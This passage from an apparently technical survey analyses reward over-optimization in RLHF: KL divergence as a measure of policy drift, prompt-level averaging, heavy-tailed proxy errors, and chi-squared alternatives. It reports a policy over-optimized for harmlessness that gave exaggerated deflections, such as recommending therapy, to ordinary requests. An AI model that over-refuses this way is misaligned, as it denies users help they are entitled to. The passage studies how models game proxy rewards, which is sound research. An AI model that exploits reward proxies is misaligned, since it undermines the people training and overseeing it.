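KL can also stall during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that RLHF code often adjusts the penalty during training to hold KL near a target. Once a run reaches the target, later checkpoints have nearly the same KL, so any change in gold reward appears as a vertical line. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, average KL went from 0.083 to 0.082 nats per token while the training margin, a measure of how strongly the policy favors preferred responses over rejected ones, grew from about 5 to about 7. That study measured KL on a fixed set of reference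 answers instead of the policy's own responses, so it may have missed further changes in the policy.

Resetting the reference policy changes the axis more abruptly, because it returns the logged KL to zero. On a plot of logged KL, checkpoints from before and after a reset then overlap. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference periodically because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training and updates shrink. *What Broke & Why* recommends keeping the original reference fixed if its purpose is to anchor the policy to the base model's abilities, and using a stronger penalty or stopping earlier instead.

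### Averaging over prompts that peak at different points

A published gold peak is the peak of an average over prompts, and individual prompts can peak elsewhere. The formula gives best-of-n the same d on every prompt, so if each prompt's gold reward follows αd − βd² with its own coefficients, the average has the same form, with the average α and the average β. The average peaks at the mean of the individual d* values weighted by β, so the prompts on which gold reward falls fastest have the most influence.

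The best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2 could be an average over two equal groups of prompts that both have α = 1:

| | Group with β = 0.3 | Group with β = 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak on the KL axis | 2.8 nats | 25 nats | 6.25 nats |
| Peak on the n axis | 43 | about 200 billion | about 1,400 |
| Gold reward at its own peak | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Gold reward at n = 1,400 | 0.63 | 1.88 | 1.25 |

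At the average peak, the first group is well past its own peak and the second is still improving. If each group could stop at its own peak, the average gold reward would be 1.67 instead of 1.25, but no experimenter could draw enough samples for the second group to reach its peak.

The mix of prompts also moves the average peak. The peak would be at 4.0 nats if three quarters of the prompts came from the first group, and at 11.1 nats if only one quarter did. Two studies that use different prompt sets can therefore report different peaks for the same policy and proxy.

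An average can even have a peak when no individual prompt does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimization favors. Suppose half the prompts gain 2(1 − e^(−d)), which always rises, and the other half lose 0.4·d, which always gets worse. The average gain peaks at 2.6 nats. Stopping there is the best single choice for the whole set, but the peak doesn't mark where the proxy starts misleading the policy, since it does so from the beginning on half the prompts and never on the rest.

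For RL, the average KL also hides differences between prompts, since the policy may have moved much farther on some than on others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a probable case. Earlier in that project, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers tracked a 52-billion-parameter policy's reward model scores separately on prompts that tested harmlessness and on ordinary requests for help. The harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while the helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. The researchers concluded that the policy was over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness.

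That conclusion rests on proxy scores and on reading the responses, because the experiment had no gold reward model. The explanation is still plausible, because a refusal is enough to score well on a harmful request and is easier to learn than giving good help. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which changes how the policy divides its KL between the two kinds of request. No single stopping point on an axis of average KL could have suited both kinds.

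## What KL misses and what other divergences measure

KL depends only on how much the probability of each response changes, not on its content or its score from either reward model. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can therefore change in ways that raise KL without affecting either reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL.

### KL with no change in reward

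Suppose a response contains 200 places where either of two words would do, such as "big" and "large", and both reward models score them equally. The reference policy picks each word half the time, and the trained policy happens to pick the first word 60% of the time. Each choice adds 0.020 nats of KL, or 4.0 nats in total if the choices are independent. The formula gives about the same KL for best-of-150, but these word choices change neither reward. If the gold reward would otherwise peak at 6.25 nats, the added KL moves the peak to 10.3 nats.

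For each prompt, the chain rule writes the KL between two policies as the sum of the divergence between their score distributions and the average divergence between their distributions over responses with the same scores. If the scores include both proxy and gold reward, the second term contains all the KL that affects neither. *Catastrophic Goodhart* applies this rule to the proxy score alone in a proof. Exponential tilting reweights responses only by proxy reward, so the second term is zero when the proxy reward is the only score.

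In principle, an experimenter could plot only the first term by scoring samples from both policies and comparing the two score distributions. But, as described earlier, they couldn't use N samples from the reference policy to certify a KL above log N.

### Large changes at little KL

Suppose the reference policy refuses half of all borderline requests and the optimized policy refuses only 10%. If the distributions of refusals and of answers are otherwise unchanged, the KL is 0.368 nats, as in the yes/no example, even if the answers run to thousands of tokens. Best-of-3 has a higher KL according to the best-of-n formula.

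KL can stay small even when a rare, harmful response becomes much more common. If the reference policy writes a dangerous response once in a million tries and the optimized policy writes it once in a hundred, the KL is 0.082 nats, less than half the formula's value for best-of-2. If the gold model scores that response 100 standard deviations below average, the average gold reward falls by one standard deviation.

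Low KL does limit changes in common behavior. Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses for bounded rewards, implies that the probability of any set of responses can change by at most √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.082 nats, this limit is about 20 percentage points.

In the *Better Call Reward* run, accuracy fell by 0.167 between the first and last of three checkpoints, although logged KL reached only 0.00725. If the logged values were in nats per response, the inequality would limit the difference in sampled-answer accuracy between those checkpoints to 0.082, about half the measured drop. Sampling error on 84 questions could explain the rest, or the log may average KL over tokens, in which case 300-token answers would put the last checkpoint at about 2.2 nats per response. The damage was real, since accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions fell by 0.43 over the whole run, but the run is weak evidence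 that so little KL can cause it.

Pinsker's inequality doesn't cover greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the KL is 0.0008 nats, but the greedy answer changes from "yes" to "no".

Small changes can also build up when a policy acts repeatedly in an environment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a policy that controls insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. It gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so the two policies' actions stayed similar, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They therefore recommend comparing how often the two policies reach each state. For language models that write a single response, this gives the same KL as comparing their distributions over responses.

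### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

*Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and proves that KL can fail completely if the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed. A reward is heavy-tailed if F̄(x), the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above x, shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, e^(tx)·F̄(x) grows without limit for every t > 0.

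If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of scoring above t from F̄(t) to c/t, where c is a constant. Scale all responses above t up by one factor and all the others down by another.
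3. The average proxy reward rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of responses now scores above t.
4. The KL is at most about (c/t)·log(1/F̄(t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, take F̄(x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, and c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t, before | After | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
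|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

If the reward were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, no policy could gain more than 0.02 at a KL of 0.0003 nats. If c grows slowly with t, the proxy reward goes to infinity while the KL still goes to zero.

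If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average can rise only by an amount that goes to zero with the KL. The policy therefore earns an enormous proxy reward with almost no gain in gold reward. This argument holds even if the error depends on the gold reward, but it requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. Strictly speaking, a model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its reward is bounded and can't be heavy-tailed. The theorem is then a guide to what happens if the tail looks heavy over the range that optimization reaches.

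The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. According to the paper, RL would more likely push up both proxy reward and KL. The paper's other results suggest that the problem isn't specific to KL. If an optimizer keeps only the responses that score above a threshold, and the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises.

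The paper also states a converse, that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed gold reward, gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. That conclusion requires the error to have a tail lighter than every exponential, which is a stronger condition. For example, if the error is exponential with mean 1 and the gold reward is standard normal, tilting can raise the proxy reward without limit but raises gold reward by no more than 1.0.

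Since the reward models the paper tested appear light-tailed, it attributes the gold peaks found by Gao and colleagues to dependence between error and gold reward. One of its examples can produce such a peak. The gold reward is standard normal. The proxy's error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when gold reward is within one standard deviation of its average, and zero otherwise. Keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 1 gives a gold gain of 0.74 at 1.0 nats. Raising the threshold to 3 gives a gain of only 0.34 at 3.0 nats, because most of the responses that pass are now mediocre ones with large errors. (The paper gives the eventual limit as zero, but the gain in fact climbs slowly back toward 1.0.)

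### Tails of two open reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed.

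Sampling provides little information about responses rarer than about one in 16,000, so the researchers also used an algorithm designed for adversarial attacks to search for high-scoring token strings. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33, but the Llama model would almost never generate it. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in proxy reward. A policy with the same KL could instead produce only the top one in 630,000 responses.

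These results make the catastrophic case look unlikely for the two models. They don't rule it out, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible text and measured the proxy's scores rather than its errors. Bounding the reward prevents unlimited proxy gains, but according to the paper, it can introduce new errors if the true reward is heavy-tailed.

### Best-of-n under other divergences

Other divergences average a different function of the same probability ratio, w = π(y)/π_ref(y). For best-of-n, the ratio at rank u is n·u^(n−1), the density derived earlier, and u is uniform under the reference policy.

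The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, which equals the average of w² minus 1:

χ² = ∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du − 1 = n²/(2n−1) − 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1).

The forward KL swaps the two policies, so it is the average of −log w under the reference policy. The average of log u is −1, which gives

forward KL = −log n + (n−1) = n − 1 − log n.

The Rényi divergence of order α is the logarithm of the average of w^α, divided by α − 1. For best-of-n it is

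log[ n^α / (α(n−1) + 1) ] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses, and it equals half the average of |w − 1|.

| n | KL | Rényi, order 2 | χ² | Forward KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 4.26 | 6.70 | 0.70 |
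| 100 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 49.3 | 94.4 | 0.945 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.22 | 499 | 992 | 0.992 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 29,999 | 59,988 | 0.9998 |

For large n, χ² is close to n/2 and forward KL is close to n, so plotting against either is nearly the same as plotting against n. In the earlier best-of-n example, gold reward peaked at n ≈ 1,400. If the plot ends at n = 60,000, that peak is 62% of the way along a KL axis, 2% along a χ² or forward KL axis, and 99% along a total variation axis.

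By Mroueh's argument, all these values are upper bounds, like the KL formula, and are exact only when no responses repeat or tie. Their error can be much larger than the error for KL. In the fair-coin example at n = 1,000, the formulas give a χ² of 499 and a KL of 5.91, while the true values are 1.0 and 0.69.

The problem with forward KL is that it largely measures how unlikely a policy has made responses that it already almost never produces. In the coin example, best-of-n makes the losing side ever rarer as n grows, so forward KL reaches 346 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising. Anyone reading the outputs would see no difference after about n = 10.

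### The case for chi-squared

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee in terms of χ². Suppose proxy and gold reward have correlation r > 0 under the reference policy, and measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations. Then for any policy,

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

The proof uses standardized rewards. The part of the proxy that gold reward doesn't predict, proxy − r·gold, has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². So proxy gain − r·gold gain is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

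No such guarantee is possible with KL in place of χ², because a correlation doesn't describe the tails. For the policies in the heavy-tail table, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats as the threshold rises, while χ² grows from about 10,000 to 100 million, so a limit on χ² would exclude them.

However, the guarantee is weak for ordinary amounts of optimization. For Gaussian rewards with r = 0.7, the theorem guarantees a gold gain of 0.31 standard deviations at best-of-4, where the actual gain is 0.72. From n = 12 onward it guarantees no gain, and at n = 1,000 it allows a loss of 18 standard deviations, where the actual result is a gain of 2.27. The theorem can therefore be used to show that a lightly optimized policy has improved, but not to find where gold reward peaks.

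Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the two divergences as penalties in RLHF, using a 70-million-parameter proxy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and five random seeds. With the best penalty strength for each, median gold reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. The 0.13 difference between χ² and KL is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL seeds, which was 0.27, compared with 0.07 across the χ² seeds.

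Laidlaw and colleagues added divergence estimators directly to the training loss, using k3 for the KL. If the code differentiated the estimators on each batch in the usual way, the penalties also differed from their labels. The gradient of k3 would be that of the forward KL, as Tang and Munos showed, and the same calculation for the χ² estimator gives half the gradient of χ² plus the gradient of the forward KL. In that case, the experiment shows the effect of adding χ² to a forward KL penalty, and does not test either penalty against the KL on the usual axis.

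A second argument for χ² starts from the size of the proxy's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well the reference policy covers a better policy by the average of π/π_ref under that better policy, which equals 1 + χ². If ε is the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the reference policy, the average size of its error under any policy π is at most

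ε·√(1 + χ²).

For best-of-n, the limit is about ε·√(n/2). With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, it is 0.11 at n = 10 and 0.35 at n = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for some combinations of reference policy, proxy and gold reward, the loss from best-of-n does grow roughly as ε·√n.

One proposed sampler penalizes χ² instead of KL. It weights each response in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds a cut-off, and gives zero weight to responses below the cut-off. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, it can make a response up to roughly 10 times as likely, whereas exponential tilting can make one up to 22,000 times as likely. This limits the damage from a rare response that the proxy badly overrates.

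On grade-school math with a weak 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, best-of-8,192 lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6%, while the χ² sampler raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter proxy, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² sampler by 12.4%. Huang and colleagues tuned the χ² penalty but not n in this comparison, and they note that many of the differences across their tasks weren't statistically significant. They plot accuracy against n and proxy reward, but not against χ².

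The worst case, a loss proportional to √n, would also be far steeper than the measured curves. In the fits of Gao and colleagues, gold reward under best-of-n eventually falls in proportion to KL, or roughly log n. χ² is therefore better suited to guarantees against unknown errors, but the existing fits give no reason to think it predicts average gold reward better than KL does.

### The case for keeping KL

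KL adds over tokens, while χ² compounds, because the values of 1 + χ² multiply when choices are independent. In the example with 200 word choices that affect neither reward, each choice contributes a factor of 1.04, and the product is about 2,550. These changes therefore look like best-of-5,100 on a χ² axis, compared with best-of-150 on a KL axis. With 800 such choices, KL rises fourfold to 16 nats, but χ² rises to about 42 trillion. Although χ² is a clearer sign of heavy-tailed errors, it makes the problem of irrelevant changes much worse.

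Taking the logarithm of 1 + χ² gives a Rényi divergence and brings the numbers back to a usable range, 7.8 for 200 choices and 31.4 for 800. However, when earlier tokens affect later ones, this divergence can't in general be written as a sum of average token-level divergences. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator relies on being able to write KL that way.

χ² is also much harder to estimate from samples. The direct method averages π/π_ref over the policy's responses, and a few enormous ratios can dominate the result. In the Gaussian example at 10 nats, estimating KL to within 10% takes about 20 samples with k1. Estimating 1 + χ² equally well takes about 49 billion. In their experiments outside language modeling, Laidlaw and colleagues stabilized training by clipping large values and discarding the top and bottom 1% when estimating χ². That makes a penalty usable, but it removes the ratios that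 distinguish χ² from KL, so the result would be unreliable as a coordinate.

KL also has the best-tested fits, including the one used to predict results in advance up to n = 60,000. Recent gold-reward studies, such as *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* and the one by Aouad and colleagues, still use KL. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the maximum mean discrepancy, but to compare the proxy's score distribution with the gold model's, not to measure how far the policy has moved. A limited search of 2025 and 2026 work found no study that plots gold reward against a policy divergence other than KL.

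An experiment could compare divergences as axes by measuring several of them for both best-of-n and PPO and checking which one brings the two methods' gold reward peaks closest together. Best-of-n data alone couldn't show which divergence makes the better axis, because all the formulas in the table increase with n. If PPO's extra KL comes mostly from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, χ² would probably put the peaks farther apart than KL does.
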